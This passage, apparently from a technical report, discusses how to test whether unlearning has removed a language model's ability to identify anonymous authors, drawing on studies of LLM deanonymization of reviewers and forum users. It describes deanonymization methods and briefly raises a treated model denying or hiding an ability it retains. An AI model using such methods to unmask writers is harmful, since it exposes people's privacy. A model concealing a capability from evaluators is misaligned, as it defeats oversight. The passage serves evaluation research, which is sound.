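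A model can also be tested on its own imitations of a named writer. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 a username and a forum and asked it to write two comments in that user's style. They then asked the same model who had written each comment. It named the target from at least one imitation in 74 of 166 cases for accounts that it rated as familiar and had identified from real comments, and in none of 149 cases for accounts that it neither knew nor had identified.

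A treated model may refuse to name a blogger but still write recognisably like her. If the untreated original can name her from the treated model's imitations but not from a reference model's, the treated model's weights probably still link her name to her style. If the original can't name her, that is only weak evidence that the link was removed, since more than half of the imitations of familiar, identifiable users also failed.

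### Topic, citations and style

A naming test records whether the model gave the right name but not how it chose that name. This matters for removal because a developer might delete a model's ability to recognise style but leave its knowledge of who works on what, and the model could then still name some authors from a text's topic.

Desai and colleagues estimated how often a model could name a paper's author from knowledge of the topic alone. They used 34 papers that appeared after Opus 5.5's training cutoff and that Pangram classified as human-written. They gave the model either five keywords or the title and abstract, and asked it to name one early-career and one senior researcher who worked on the problem. The instructions said that this was not a question about who wrote the paper. One of the two researchers named was a co-author for 12% of the papers when the model saw only keywords,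 and for 53% when it saw the title and abstract. When they gave the model the full text and asked it to name the authors, the figure was 76%.

If a developer removed all recognition of style from such a model, it might therefore still score around 53% on these papers, and a tester who expected a score of zero would wrongly conclude that the removal had failed. The gap between 53% and 76% doesn't measure style alone, because a full paper also contains citations, technical details and references to earlier projects. The gap is also only eight papers out of 34.

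Identifying a peer reviewer depends much less on the topic of the paper under review. Opus 5.5 named the reviewer for 28.4% of the journal reviews when given the review itself, but for only 2.0% when given the paper's title and abstract instead. Reviewers sometimes cite their own work, though, which makes them easier to identify. They did so in 106 of the 1,559 journal reviews, and Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 80% of those, compared with 17% of the others. The researchers could not repeat these checks on the ICML reviews without a new ethics approval, so nobody knows how much of the 55% result there comes from self-citation or specialist knowledge.

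The researchers tried to separate style from content by having Argon rewrite each text twice, making the author's style harder to identify while keeping the meaning. Opus 5.5's accuracy fell from 41% to 16% on the volunteers' private reviews and from 17% to 10% on Reddit comments, but only from 35% to 31% on papers. Of 34 stories by writers very familiar to the model, it correctly attributed 32 from the originals and an average of 27.5 from the rewrites. The large fall on private reviews suggests that style matters a great deal there, although rewriting may also blur telling details.

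A tester could give both the originals and the rewrites to a model before and after treatment. If the treatment removed only the recognition of style, accuracy on the originals should fall to about the level of the rewrites, and accuracy on the rewrites should hardly change. If accuracy on both falls to zero, the treatment either destroyed knowledge about the people or taught the model to avoid naming anyone. If the model is still more accurate on the originals, it can still use style. These predictions hold only as far as the rewriting removes style, and Desai and colleagues had no treated model on which to check them.

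The models' explanations are weaker evidence, because a model writes them as part of its answer and they may not describe how it arrived at the name. In a sample of 5,000 ICML reviews, Fable 5.2 was right more often when its explanation mentioned earlier research or technical reasoning, and less often when its explanation mentioned the review's form and layout.

### Answers that name nobody

The models rarely refused through the API. Fable 5.2 left 14 of the 1,258 Reddit comments unanswered. It declined 11 in writing, and Anthropic's filters blocked the other three requests. Through Claude Code, it gave no answer on 323 of the same comments. The refusal count can therefore be many times higher through one route than through the other.

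The researchers tested this with 500 Reddit comments, including all 72 from accounts very familiar to Fable 5.2. They sent every comment through both routes with two prompts, the long one from the main study and a short one. The counts below are theirs. The percentages are calculated from those counts, first with replies that named nobody treated as errors, and then with those replies excluded.

| Route and prompt | Named someone | Named the right account | Accuracy, non-answers as errors | Accuracy, non-answers dropped |
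|---|---|---|---|---|
| API, long prompt | 480 | 181 | 36% | 38% |
| API, short prompt | 296 | 157 | 31% | 53% |
| Claude Code, long prompt | 291 | 145 | 29% | 50% |
| Claude Code, short prompt | 34 | 22 | 4% | 65% |

Every row describes the same model, with unchanged weights, tested on the same comments. Someone who mistook the first row for an original model and the last for its treated version would therefore reach a wrong conclusion under either scoring method. If non-answers count as errors, accuracy drops from 36% to 4%, and the ability would seem to be nearly gone. If non-answers are excluded, accuracy rises from 38% to 65%, and the treated model would seem much better at the task.

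The two scores are related by a simple formula. If $r$ is the share of texts on which the model names nobody and $a$ is its accuracy on the rest, then the score with non-answers counted as errors is

$$s = (1 - r)\,a.$$

In the last row, $r$ is 0.932 and $a$ is 0.647, so $s$ is 0.044. A low $s$ can come from a high $r$, a low $a$ or both, and only a low $a$ suggests that the model has lost the ability. But $a$ can also mislead, because it covers only the texts for which the model gives an answer. If the model names someone only when its confidence is very high, $a$ rises even though its ability hasn't changed.

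If the model had always named someone, its accuracy would have been between $s$, if it were wrong on all the texts where it named no one, and $s + r$, if it were right on all of them. That range is 36% to 40% for the long prompt through the API and 4% to 98% for the short prompt through Claude Code. A tester can learn almost nothing from the second range about what the weights contain. If a treated model refuses most requests, a naming test can't show that the ability has gone, however many texts the tester uses.

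When Fable 5.2 gave no name, it sometimes refused, citing privacy or the harm of naming the wrong person, and sometimes said that any name would be a guess. Through the API, it mostly said the latter about writers it did not know well, as one would expect from an honest model. Through Claude Code, many of these replies became refusals, even for familiar writers. After treatment, a shift towards "I can't tell" would be suspicious if it affected writers whom the original model recognised reliably, because the model might have lost the ability or might only be denying it.

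Models sometimes also listed their evidence and then concluded that the author was "anonymous". Fable 5.2 did this 151 times in the main study, usually on the grounds that the evidence was too thin. The published counts of answered texts imply that most of these replies were counted as errors in the accuracy figures, while refusals and blocked requests were excluded. Counting them as errors has little effect here, but it could matter a lot for a model that had learned to answer "anonymous" instead of refusing. For journal reviews, about half of the replies that named nobody said that AI had written the text or helped with it, and Pangram flagged 93% of those texts as AI-written. These replies may be correct about AI use, which the test did not measure.

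A report on a naming test should give the refusal rate and the accuracy on answered texts as separate figures. It should count "can't tell" and "anonymous" replies separately from refusals. Where possible, it should break down both figures by how familiar the writers were to the original model.

The evaluation should also report calibration, how closely the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. On the recent texts, Fable 5.2's stated confidence averaged 17% and its accuracy was 27%. When its stated confidence was at least 25%, its accuracy was 87%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's stated confidence averaged 43% but its accuracy was 5%, so its stated confidence is of little use.

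Calibration helps when two models name an author for different numbers of texts. If the original model names someone for 480 texts and the treated one for 100, the tester can compare the treated model's answers with the original's 100 most confident ones. This comparison is fairer as long as the original model's more confident answers are also more accurate.

The score can be more sensitive when a model gives several ranked guesses. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) reports an open-world test on news articles that checked whether the true author was the agent's first guess and whether the author was among its first three. An author who dropped from first place to third after treatment would still count as identified on the second measure.

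Confident mistakes are worth counting separately. Only 0.3% of Fable 5.2's answers on the recent texts named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence. A model of this kind normally reports low confidence when it has little information. If a treated version began to give confident wrong names for writers whom the original had recognised, it would therefore be more likely to have learned to substitute names than to have lost the ability to recognise them. Low confidence would be harder to interpret, because training can change the confidence a model reports as easily as the name it gives.

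## Tests with a list of candidate authors

A model that cannot produce an author's name may still be able to pick it from a list. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) first asked models to name a scientific paper's likely authors from its title and abstract alone. The answers were too patchy to analyse and often included people outside the dataset. They then supplied five names, one of which was right. Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model, ranked the true author first for 42% of the papers, compared with 20% expected from random guessing.

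The score depends heavily on how the tester builds the list of candidates. The same unlearned model can appear to have kept all of its attribution ability on one list and lost it on another.

### One post, three tests

Suppose that a blogger has written an unsigned post of 600 words. A tester can give it to a model in three ways.

| Test | What the model gets | Right answer | Score from guessing |
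|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | The post and one signed text | "Same author" or "different authors" | 50%, if half of the pairs match |
| Closed set | The post and $N$ candidates, always including the blogger | The blogger | $1/N$ |
| Open set | The post and $N$ candidates, sometimes without the blogger | The blogger, or "none of these" | Depends on how often she is listed and how often the model answers "none" |

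Verification results are easy to misread when matching and non-matching pairs are not equally common. *AIDBench* (Wen, Guo and Zhang, 2024), a set of authorship tests for language models, tested several models on pairs of articles from the *Guardian*. One of them, Baichuan2, answered "same author" almost every time, so it found at least 95% of the matching pairs. Its precision, the share of its "same author" answers that were right, was 75% when three quarters of the pairs matched, 51% when half did and 25% when a quarter did. Its precision was almost equal to the share of matching pairs in each test, so it showed hardly any ability to tell the writers apart.

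For a closed set, the usual score is top-1 accuracy, the share of texts for which the model ranks the true author first. Top-$k$ accuracy is the share for which the true author is among the first $k$, and guessing among $N$ candidates scores $k/N$. The mean reciprocal rank gives each text 1 if the true author is ranked first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on, then averages over all the texts. It drops when the true author falls from second place to fourth, while top-1 accuracy stays the same. With five candidates, guessing gives a mean reciprocal rank of 0.46, and Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.62 in Gloire and Mitra's test.

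The $1/N$ rule fails if the list consists of texts rather than people. In one test by Wen and colleagues, the model saw ten research papers by each of two authors. One paper served as the query, and nine of the other 19 were by the same person, so a random pick was right 47% of the time. A random set of five contained at least one correct paper 98% of the time, so GPT-4-turbo's score of 93–100% on that measure is no evidence of skill. Its first choice was right at least 80% of the time, which is above the 47% expected by chance.

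A score below chance can be a sign of denial, but untreated models and people sometimes score below chance too. In a test with five authors and 50 papers, Qwen1.5-72B had a correct paper among its first five choices at most 33% of the time. Random picks would do so 66% of the time. The long prompt is a likely cause, because the share of the model's first choices that were correct rose from 13% to 54% after a search tool cut the list to ten papers. Gloire and Mitra also tested 20 graduate researchers, who put the true author first in 11 of 100 judgments. If the judgments were independent, random guessing would score that low only about 1% of the time. The wrong candidates may have been better known. A below-chance score suggests denial only if the original model did better on the same list.

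### The effect of pool size

Suppose that the model scores every candidate on how well they fit the post and picks the highest scorer. Let $q$ be the probability that any one wrong candidate outscores the blogger. She comes first only if none of the $N-1$ wrong candidates beats her. If those contests are independent, the probabilities multiply:

$$\text{top-1 accuracy} = (1-q)^{N-1}.$$

Now let unlearning raise $q$ from 0.001 to 0.01.

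| Candidates | Before ($q = 0.001$) | After ($q = 0.01$) | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 91% | 10% |
| 100 | 91% | 37% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.004% | 0.1% |

The treated model still ranks the blogger above 99% of other writers, so the ability is far from removed. A tester who used ten candidates would report that the unlearning had barely worked, but with 1,000 candidates the same model would seem to have lost the ability altogether.

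The last figure in the "after" column is lower than the score from guessing because the formula wrongly assumes that the contests are independent. The blogger competes in all of them, so if she wrote this post in an unusual mood, her score drops against every rival at once. The error is greatest for a model with no information. Any single rival then beats the blogger half the time, so $q$ is 0.5 and the formula gives 0.2% for ten candidates, when the true figure is 10%.

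Some texts are also easier to attribute than others. Suppose that half of the blogger's posts are so distinctive that no rival ever outscores her, while $q$ is 0.02 for the other half. The average $q$ is still 0.01, but accuracy is now 92% with ten candidates, 57% with 100 and 50% with 1,000. It doesn't fall below 50% however many candidates are added, because the distinctive posts are always attributed correctly.

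Real curves can be even flatter. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tried to match the LinkedIn profiles of 987 people to their accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, after removing names and links from the accounts. Their system could decline to answer, so they measured recall at 90% precision, which is the share of people it matched correctly when the confidence threshold was set so that nine out of ten of its matches were right. The right-hand column shows what the formula predicts from the result for ten candidates. The comparison is loose because recall at 90% precision is not quite the same as top-1 accuracy.

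| Candidates | Measured recall at 90% precision | Predicted with a single $q$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 90% |
| 100 | 82% | 31% |
| 1,000 | 68% | Nearly 0% |
| 10,000 | 63% | Nearly 0% |
| 89,000 | 55% | Nearly 0% |

The researchers found that recall fell by about nine percentage points each time the pool of candidate authors grew tenfold. Applying that rate to other data would be a mistake, because people who link their accounts in public are probably easier to match than people who hide.

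The formula can predict accuracy quite well over a short range of candidate numbers. In an early study, *Can Large Language Models Identify Authorship?*, Huang, Chen and Shu (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo writing samples from 10 or 20 candidates. With 20 candidates instead of 10, its best accuracy fell from 90% to 80% on corporate emails, exactly as the formula predicts, and from 87% to 63% on blog posts, where the formula predicts 74%. The ten-candidate figures come from only 30 texts each, so these results are weak evidence for or against the formula.

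Changing the instructions affected accuracy more than doubling the number of candidates did. The 87% on blogs came from a prompt that told GPT-4 Turbo to ignore the topic and look at features such as punctuation, rare words and misspellings. When simply asked to identify the author, the same model scored 37% with ten candidates and 35% with 20. A tester who used only the simple request would have missed most of the model's ability.

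A report on unlearning should show accuracy as a curve over pool sizes, for example 2, 10, 100 and 1,000, with the same prompts throughout, because large pools can reveal slight damage to the ability and small pools can reveal faint traces that survive. Another experiment by Lermen and colleagues, on Reddit accounts, is a good example of how to build the lists. Each smaller pool was part of the larger ones and always contained the true match, and the researchers repeated the random draw several times. A tester would plot the original, treated and reference models on the same axes. If the treated model is more accurate than the reference model at any pool size, some information about the authors probably remains.

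### Searching thousands of candidates

Writing samples from 1,000 people may not fit into a prompt, and models handle very long prompts badly. *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) addresses this with a knockout tournament. First, a separate embedding model picks the 2,000 texts closest to the query. This model turns each text into a list of numbers, and similar texts get similar numbers. The researchers then shuffle the 2,000 texts into groups of ten, and a language model chooses the two in each group that most resemble the query in style. The winners go into new groups until no more than 20 remain. Each search runs five such tournaments with fresh shuffles, and texts that keep winning get the highest total score.

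The main test used 147,367 anonymous reviews from three years of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Nine volunteers submitted 25 of their own reviews and reported which of the texts that came back were also theirs. At least one was among the first five in 28% of cases and among the first 20 in 44%. The chance of finding one by picking $k$ texts at random from $N$, when $m$ of them are by the right person, is

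$$1 - \binom{N-m}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k} \approx \frac{km}{N}.$$

Twenty random picks from 44,770 reviews, four of which match, would include a match 0.18% of the time, and the researchers put the average over the three years at 0.13%. The 44% result is plainly better than chance, but it is based on only 25 reviews, 11 of them successes, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 27% to 63%. The range could be wider still because several reviews came from the same person.

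On 15,000 blog posts by 1,500 people, the method ranked a post by the right author in the top 20 for 94% of queries. When Zhang and Zhang replaced the successive rounds with a single one, using the same language model, the figure dropped to 68%. A comparison of a model before and after unlearning therefore has to keep the whole procedure fixed, because a better tournament could hide the effect of unlearning.

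The embedding model is a bigger problem for such a comparison, because unlearning does not change it. In the LinkedIn experiment, Lermen and colleagues found that embedding search alone reached 26% recall at 90% precision among 89,000 accounts. Adding language models that chose from the best 100 matches and checked the choice raised recall to about 54%. If a developer applied unlearning to one of those language models and the system still reached 26%, that model might be contributing nothing. The tester needs to measure the search alone and count only the improvement over it.

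A filter can also remove the right answer before the treated model sees it. In the Reddit experiment, the true match was among the 15 closest profiles for about 80% of accounts, so no model that chose from those 15 could score higher than that. The loss was greater in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, which describes a system that looks for the author of a news article. When GPT-4.1 compiled a list of 20 suspects from memory and web search, the list included the true author only 1.2% of the time. With a prepared database of journalists and their articles, this rose to 78%, but the system's first choice was right for just 7.8% of all articles. A tester can't conclude much about the language model from a low final score like this one without separating search failures from comparison failures.

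### When the true author may be missing

An investigator with a list of suspects seldom knows that the author is on it. Suppose the author is on the list in 10% of cases, and the model names the right person in 60% of those cases and otherwise answers "none of these". Suppose also that when the author is missing, the model names someone 5% of the time.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 texts have their author on the list, and the model names 60 of these authors correctly. For the other 900 texts, it wrongly names a listed candidate 45 times, a false-naming rate of 5%. Only 60 of the 105 names it gives are right, so its precision is 57%. Precision is this low because the 5% rate applies to nine times as many texts as have their author on the list.

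Lermen and colleagues give the general formula. Let $\pi$ be the share of texts whose author is listed. Of those texts, let $T$ be the share for which the model names the right person, and $M$ the share for which it names the wrong one. Let $F$ be the share of the remaining texts for which it names anybody. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi T}{\pi T + \pi M + (1-\pi)F}.$$

The example above sets $M$ to zero. If the model also named the wrong candidate for 10% of the texts whose author is listed, precision would fall from 57% to 52%. With $M$ still at zero, the same model's precision would fall from 57% to 11% if the author were on the list in only 1% of cases.

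Wen and colleagues observed this effect with GPT-4-turbo on the *Guardian* pairs. As the share of matching pairs fell from 75% to 50% to 25%, its precision fell from 90% to 74% to 46%, while its recall stayed between 49% and 55%. Judging by the published figures, it wrongly matched between 16% and 22% of the pairs by different authors, so most of the drop in precision came from the change in the mix of pairs. Two testers who used different mixes could therefore disagree about whether the same treated model was good at matching texts by author.

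For judging removal, $T$ and $F$ are more useful than precision because neither depends on how often the author is listed. They also help show whether a model has lost the ability to recognize an author or just names authors less readily. If unlearning lowers $T$ from 60% to 20% while $F$ stays at 5%, the model has become worse at telling the blogger from strangers. If $F$ instead drops to about 0.3%, the model may tell them apart as well as before but require stronger evidence before naming anyone. (The 0.3% assumes that scores for present and absent authors follow bell curves of equal width.) Training a model to answer "none of these" could produce this second pattern, and a closed-set test, which forces a choice, should then show little loss.

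An F1 score, which combines precision and recall, does not show this difference. The stylometry-assisted agent had to decide which of its target journalists, if any, had written an article, and half of the test articles were by other people. Its F1 score was 0.83 with one target, 0.60 with three and 0.36 with ten. The decline could come from missing targets' articles, confusing one target with another or attributing other people's articles to a target, and the score does not show how much each kind of error contributed.

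Estimating $F$ takes a great many texts. Lermen and colleagues report that their Reddit system kept at least 9% recall at 90% precision even if only one account in 10,000 had a match. That requires $F$ to be at most about one in a million. They measured $F$ on 5,000 accounts without a match, so the estimate must rest on seeing no false matches. By the rule of three, zero false matches in 5,000 accounts is compatible with a true rate as high as 0.06%, which would put precision under 2%. They warn that their estimates vary a lot when matches are rare. A claim that a treated model would almost never identify anyone in practice has the same weakness if it relies on a few hundred texts.

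### Style, topic and biography

A list test measures how well a model recognizes authors by any means the materials allow. Gloire and Mitra's models chose the right one of five candidates 69% of the time when the other four were random researchers, but only 42% when the other four worked on similar problems. Much of the higher score must have come from matching a paper's subject to a person's field. The 42% probably also reflects research interests, though more specific ones, since the models saw an abstract and a list of names but no samples of anyone's prose. The number and difficulty of the candidates have to stay the same in a before-and-after test.

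Lermen and colleagues say that their system relies mainly on what people write about. For the Reddit experiment, they had a model summarise each account as a list of traits such as a home city, a profession or an unusual hobby. They told it to leave out an analytical tone or a wordy style as too common to help. The system still reached 67% recall at 90% precision among 10,000 candidates, with a gap of a year between the two halves of each person's posts. In a separate experiment on film discussions, recall rose from 3% for people who had mentioned one film in both halves of their data to 48% for those who had mentioned ten or more. A model that could not recognise writing style might do nearly as well on either task.

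In the *Guardian* test, Wen and colleagues paired articles by one author on different topics, and articles by different authors on the same topic, so that a model that relied on topic would tend to get both kinds wrong. Their research-paper test did not control for topic in this way. In that test, GPT-4-turbo's first choice among papers by five authors was right 70% of the time with a general prompt and 53% of the time with a prompt to ignore the topic. This suggests that topic helped the model, but with ten groups of authors the difference could be noise.

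| Test | What the model gets about each candidate | Main clues | Ability tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, *Guardian* pairs | One article | Style | Comparison of supplied texts |
| Huang and colleagues | Writing samples | Style, perhaps with help from topic | Comparison of supplied texts |
| *Assessing Deanonymization Risks* | A profile drawn from up to 500 articles | Measured features of style and tone | Comparison of supplied texts |
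| Zhang and Zhang | Unsigned texts | Style for the language model, mostly topic for the filter | Comparison of supplied texts |
| Lermen and colleagues | Summaries of profiles or posts | Jobs, places and interests | Comparison of supplied texts |
| Gloire and Mitra | A name | Research topic | Recognition from memory |

The right-hand column shows what each task mainly requires. Some of these models were probably trained on the Reddit posts or the blogs, so memorization may have helped them a little.

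### What success on a list shows after unlearning

Only Gloire and Mitra's test comes close to measuring whether the model still connects a name to a body of work, which is the question most unlearning raises. The other tests provide that connection in the prompt, so a model may still pass them after unlearning just by comparing texts.

Models can pick the right author from a list even when they are unlikely to have learned about that person in training. *I Can Find You in Seconds!* (Choi, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested attribution of computer code, using files from single-author projects that were only months old to limit the chance that the models had trained on them. With one sample from each of 500 programmers, a tournament ranked the right programmer first up to 65% of the time, compared with 0.2% for guessing. The result may not apply to prose, because programmers may have more rigid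 habits than essayists.

To separate the two abilities, a tester can present the same candidates in three forms. The figures below are invented, for ten candidates.

| List | Original model | Treated model |
|---|---|---|
| Names only | 80% | 12% |
| Samples labelled A to J | 70% | 69% |
| Names and samples | 92% | 70% |

This treated model compares texts as well as the original did, but the names no longer improve its score. The result is consistent with removal of the stored link between name and writing, but also with denial, since a model can learn to ignore a name. If the treated model had scored 85% on the third list, that would have shown that the names still helped and the link had survived. Memory can also affect results on the second list, because a model might recognise both the post and the samples as the blogger's without saying so. Running the same test with writers the model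 has never encountered gives an idea of how well it can do by comparison alone.

A list of candidates can also let the model find the right name by elimination. Suppose the blogger appears beside nine famous columnists, and unlearning has erased everything about her and nothing about them. Given one of her posts, the model can tell that none of the columnists wrote it and choose her. It could score close to 100% without knowing her at all. An open-set test can detect this by including posts by people who are not on the list. If the model picks the blogger just as often for those posts, it is not recognising her. Filling the list with other authors whom the developer tried to remove also helps, because the model then has nobody to rule out.

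A treated model may also refuse to choose from a list. In work on the stylometry-assisted agent, refusals depended heavily on how the request was worded. Refusals need to be counted separately, as in open-world naming. If the tester can see the probability the model gives to each candidate's label, they can rank the candidates without a written answer.

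## Stylometric baselines, held-out authors and tests of other skills

If a treated model picks the right author from ten candidates 70% of the time, it may have kept its ability, or the candidates may write so differently that a program counting common words would do as well. A tester can check by running such a program, a conventional stylometric classifier, on the same test. The classifier has no information about the authors except the signed samples it receives, so its score shows how well the test texts can be attributed from those samples alone.

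### Burrows's Delta

John Burrows introduced Delta in 2002 as a way to compare how often writers use very common words. Pronin and Kazartsev (2026), in *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics*, set out the calculation. Let $p_i$ be the share of a text's words that are word $i$, and let $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ be the mean and standard deviation of that share across the whole collection of texts. The z-score $z_i = (p_i - \mu_i)/\sigma_i$ measures how unusual the text's use of the word is. For two texts $A$ and $B$, Delta is the average difference in z-scores over $n$ common words:

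$$\Delta_{AB} = \frac{d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_n}{n}, \qquad d_i = \left|z_i(A) - z_i(B)\right| = \frac{\left|p_i(A) - p_i(B)\right|}{\sigma_i}.$$

The means cancel, which leaves the difference in frequency divided by the word's usual variation. The candidate with the lowest Delta is the most likely author.

In the invented example below, a tester compares an unsigned post with samples from a blogger and a rival. Frequencies are per 1,000 words.

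| Word | Standard deviation | Post | Blogger | Rival | Post to blogger, in z-scores | Post to rival, in z-scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 8 | 58 | 54 | 58 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| of | 5 | 20 | 21 | 22.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| but | 1 | 6.5 | 6 | 4 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| **Delta** | | | | | **0.4** | **1.0** |

The blogger is the closer match by Delta. Without the division by $\sigma_i$, the rival would have been closer, because the raw differences add up to 5.5 for the blogger and 5.0 for the rival. Writers vary a lot in how often they use "the", so a difference of four per 1,000 means little, while a difference of 2.5 for "but" is large.

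Real studies count far more distinct words than this example does, and they need long texts. In a 600-word post, one extra "but" raises its rate by 1.7 per 1,000, which is 1.7 standard deviations in this example. If Delta fails on short posts, that is only weak evidence that they are hard to attribute.

Delta can also identify the right author from words that don't reflect style. *Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts* (2026) warns that characters' names, such as "Oliver" or "Edwin", create large frequency differences unrelated to style. Pronin and Kazartsev split the total into each word's contribution, so a tester can see which words most affect the result and remove the names. In the example, "but" accounts for 2.5 of the 3.0 points that separate the post from the rival's samples.

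### Character n-grams and style embeddings

A character n-gram is a run of $n$ characters, including spaces and punctuation. The phrase "but the" contains the 3-grams "but", "ut ", "t t" and so on. The program counts the n-grams in each text, usually with a weighting called TF-IDF that favors those that are rare in other texts. A linear classifier then uses the signed samples to learn a weight $w_{aj}$ for each author $a$ and n-gram $j$. If $x_j$ is the weighted count in an unsigned text, each author's score is

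$$s_a = c_a + \sum_j w_{aj}\,x_j,$$

where $c_a$ is a constant, and the highest score wins. Support vector machines, which *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026) uses alongside Delta, are a common way to learn such weights. Character n-grams pick up word endings, spelling and punctuation, so they get more out of a short text than counts of whole words do. They also pick up the topic, since a post about Python is full of the letters in "Python".

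A style embedding model works like the embedding models that search large candidate pools, but it is trained to place texts by the same author close together. One of the best known is LUAR (Learning Universal Authorship Representations). *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that LUAR was trained on millions of Reddit posts with contrastive learning, which teaches the network to distinguish texts by the same author from texts by different authors. LUAR can compare writers who were not in its training data, whereas an n-gram classifier has to be trained from scratch for each new set of candidates.

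The amount of text greatly affects how well LUAR tells authors apart. *PersonalBench* (2026) reports a test of LUAR on 2,500 pairs of blog samples by the same author and 2,500 pairs by different authors. The test measured AUC, the chance that a same-author pair gets a higher similarity score than a different-author pair, so guessing would score 0.5. LUAR scored 0.76 with one post per sample and 0.96 with five. A TF-IDF baseline scored 0.54. A tester who gives LUAR only one post per candidate could badly underestimate how identifiable the candidates are.

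*How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) compared six embeddings on pairs of reviews from 2,114 authors. The best one, a version of LUAR, still failed for some authors, placing their two reviews as far apart as reviews by different people.

### How the baselines compare with language models

Conventional methods did poorly in early tests. In Huang and colleagues' test on blog posts with ten candidates, GPT-4 Turbo scored 87%, BERT, an older language model trained as a classifier, scored 50%, and TF-IDF scored 20%. With 20 candidates, TF-IDF scored 5%, the same as guessing. But each comparison used 30 to 60 texts, and the classifiers seem to have had very little writing by each candidate to learn from.

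Style embeddings come closer to the language models' accuracy. On the 2019 fiction benchmark, the style-transfer method of Miralles-González and colleagues reached 89% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, while two versions of the LUAR embedding scored 62% and 70%, and another embedding, STAR, scored 76%. On corporate emails, LUAR scored 16–18% and the language models scored 21–24%.

*AuthBench* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, 2026), the broadest recent comparison, tested 47 neural models and three conventional methods on texts in ten languages. In one task, a method had to find another text by the same author among 21,808 candidates. The best model, a general-purpose text embedding, ranked a correct text in its top five for 25.8% of queries, compared with 25.4% for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and 19.7% for character n-grams with TF-IDF. The gap between neural and conventional methods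 was much wider in verification, where a method decides whether two texts have the same author. The equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common, was 7.6% for the best Llama model and 21.3% for the best conventional method.

The researchers averaged each language model's internal activations into a vector and compared the vectors. They did not ask the models any questions, so the results may understate what a large model can do with a good prompt.

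The results by genre are more useful for choosing test texts. The table shows how often a correct text was among the first five choices. The last column gives the highest score among the models that the paper compares by genre, which slightly favors the neural models.

| Genre | Character n-grams with TF-IDF | Best neural model |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers | 61% | 84% |
| Literature | 32% | 54% |
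| News | 17% | 31% |
| Social media | 20% | 24% |
| Blogs | 9% | 23% |
| Product reviews | 5% | 12% |

Even a program that only counts characters can identify who wrote a research paper, probably because most researchers keep to one subject. A treated model's success on research papers is therefore weak evidence that the ability remains, and success on blog posts would be more informative. A tester can run the character-counting program as a baseline before the main test and favor texts on which the original model clearly beats it.

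### Reading the two scores together

The stylometric baseline always has signed samples to learn from, but a model that names authors from memory does not. The same pair of baseline and model scores can therefore mean different things when the model compares texts with signed samples and when it names authors from memory.

| Baseline | Treated model | If the model received writing samples | If the model received only names |
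|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The texts are easy, so the model may have lost its advantage from memory | The model probably still links the names to the writing or its subject |
| High | Low | The model fails where counting characters succeeds, which suggests refusal, denial or damage | Fits removal from memory, but also refusal and denial |
| Low | High | The model reads style better than the baseline, or remembers the authors | Strong evidence that stored links survive |
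| Low | Low | The test may be too hard to show anything | The test may be too hard to show anything |

When the treated model and the stylometric baseline both score low, the tester can learn about the treatment only if the original model scored well above guessing. If the original scored 80%, for example, the fall is real, even though the baseline also did badly.

The treated model's score is easy to misread when it only matches the baseline. Suppose that with ten candidates and writing samples, the original model scores 90%, an n-gram classifier 60% and the treated model 61%. Guessing would score 10%, so the treated model clearly has some attribution ability. But the classifier scored almost as high with no stored knowledge of any author, so the 29 points the treated model lost could be exactly what memory used to add. A reference model that never saw these authors would help here. If it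 also scores about 61%, the treated model's score is no evidence that it still remembers them.

A baseline can also succeed on content alone. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) reports a classifier that identified who wrote real research abstracts 53.2% of the time, compared with 0.5% for guessing. When a language model wrote style-neutral abstracts from the same outlines, the classifier still scored 31.0%, so more than half of its accuracy did not depend on the authors' wording. A tester can run the baseline on neutral rewrites to get a content-only score for the same texts, much as Desai and colleagues did for a language model with keywords and abstracts.

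### Splits by text, topic, genre and author

A split determines what the test texts may share with the unlearning data. If the tester reuses texts from the unlearning run, accuracy may fall only because the model forgot those texts. Each split in the table rules out a narrow explanation of this kind.

| Split | Test texts | What a fall in accuracy would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| By text | Other texts by the target authors | The effect goes beyond particular documents |
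| By topic | Target authors on subjects missing from the unlearning data | The effect goes beyond the link between an author and a subject |
| By genre | Target authors in another kind of writing, such as emails instead of posts | The effect reaches habits that the author keeps across genres |
| By author | Texts by held-out authors | The general ability is weaker, or refusals have spread |

Shetty, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wrote the Book?*, show how to build strict splits. Their "authors" are ten language models, each of which wrote dozens of whole books. For each author, they put some genres in the training data and kept others for testing. For the split by author, they held out one language model at a time and repeated the test ten times. They also cut 1,500 tokens from both ends of every book, because those pages often contain the title and the author's name. Existing attribution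 methods lost up to 70% of their performance on unseen authors when they had 10–35 training books per author, and up to 90% with three to five. The losses might differ for human authors, but a classifier's score on familiar authors is a poor guide to its score on new ones.

*When Writing Style Drifts* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned Gemma model and a conventional classifier both got much worse at verification when the two texts came from different genres. A Gemma model trained on a mixture of genres did better on every cross-genre test than models trained on the pair of genres being tested. Much of the loss therefore came from narrow training data rather than from a lack of stable habits in the writing. Opus 4.7 also recognised Kelsey Piper in several genres, so unlearning that uses only a blogger's posts might leave a model able to recognise that blogger's fiction.

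### Target authors and held-out authors

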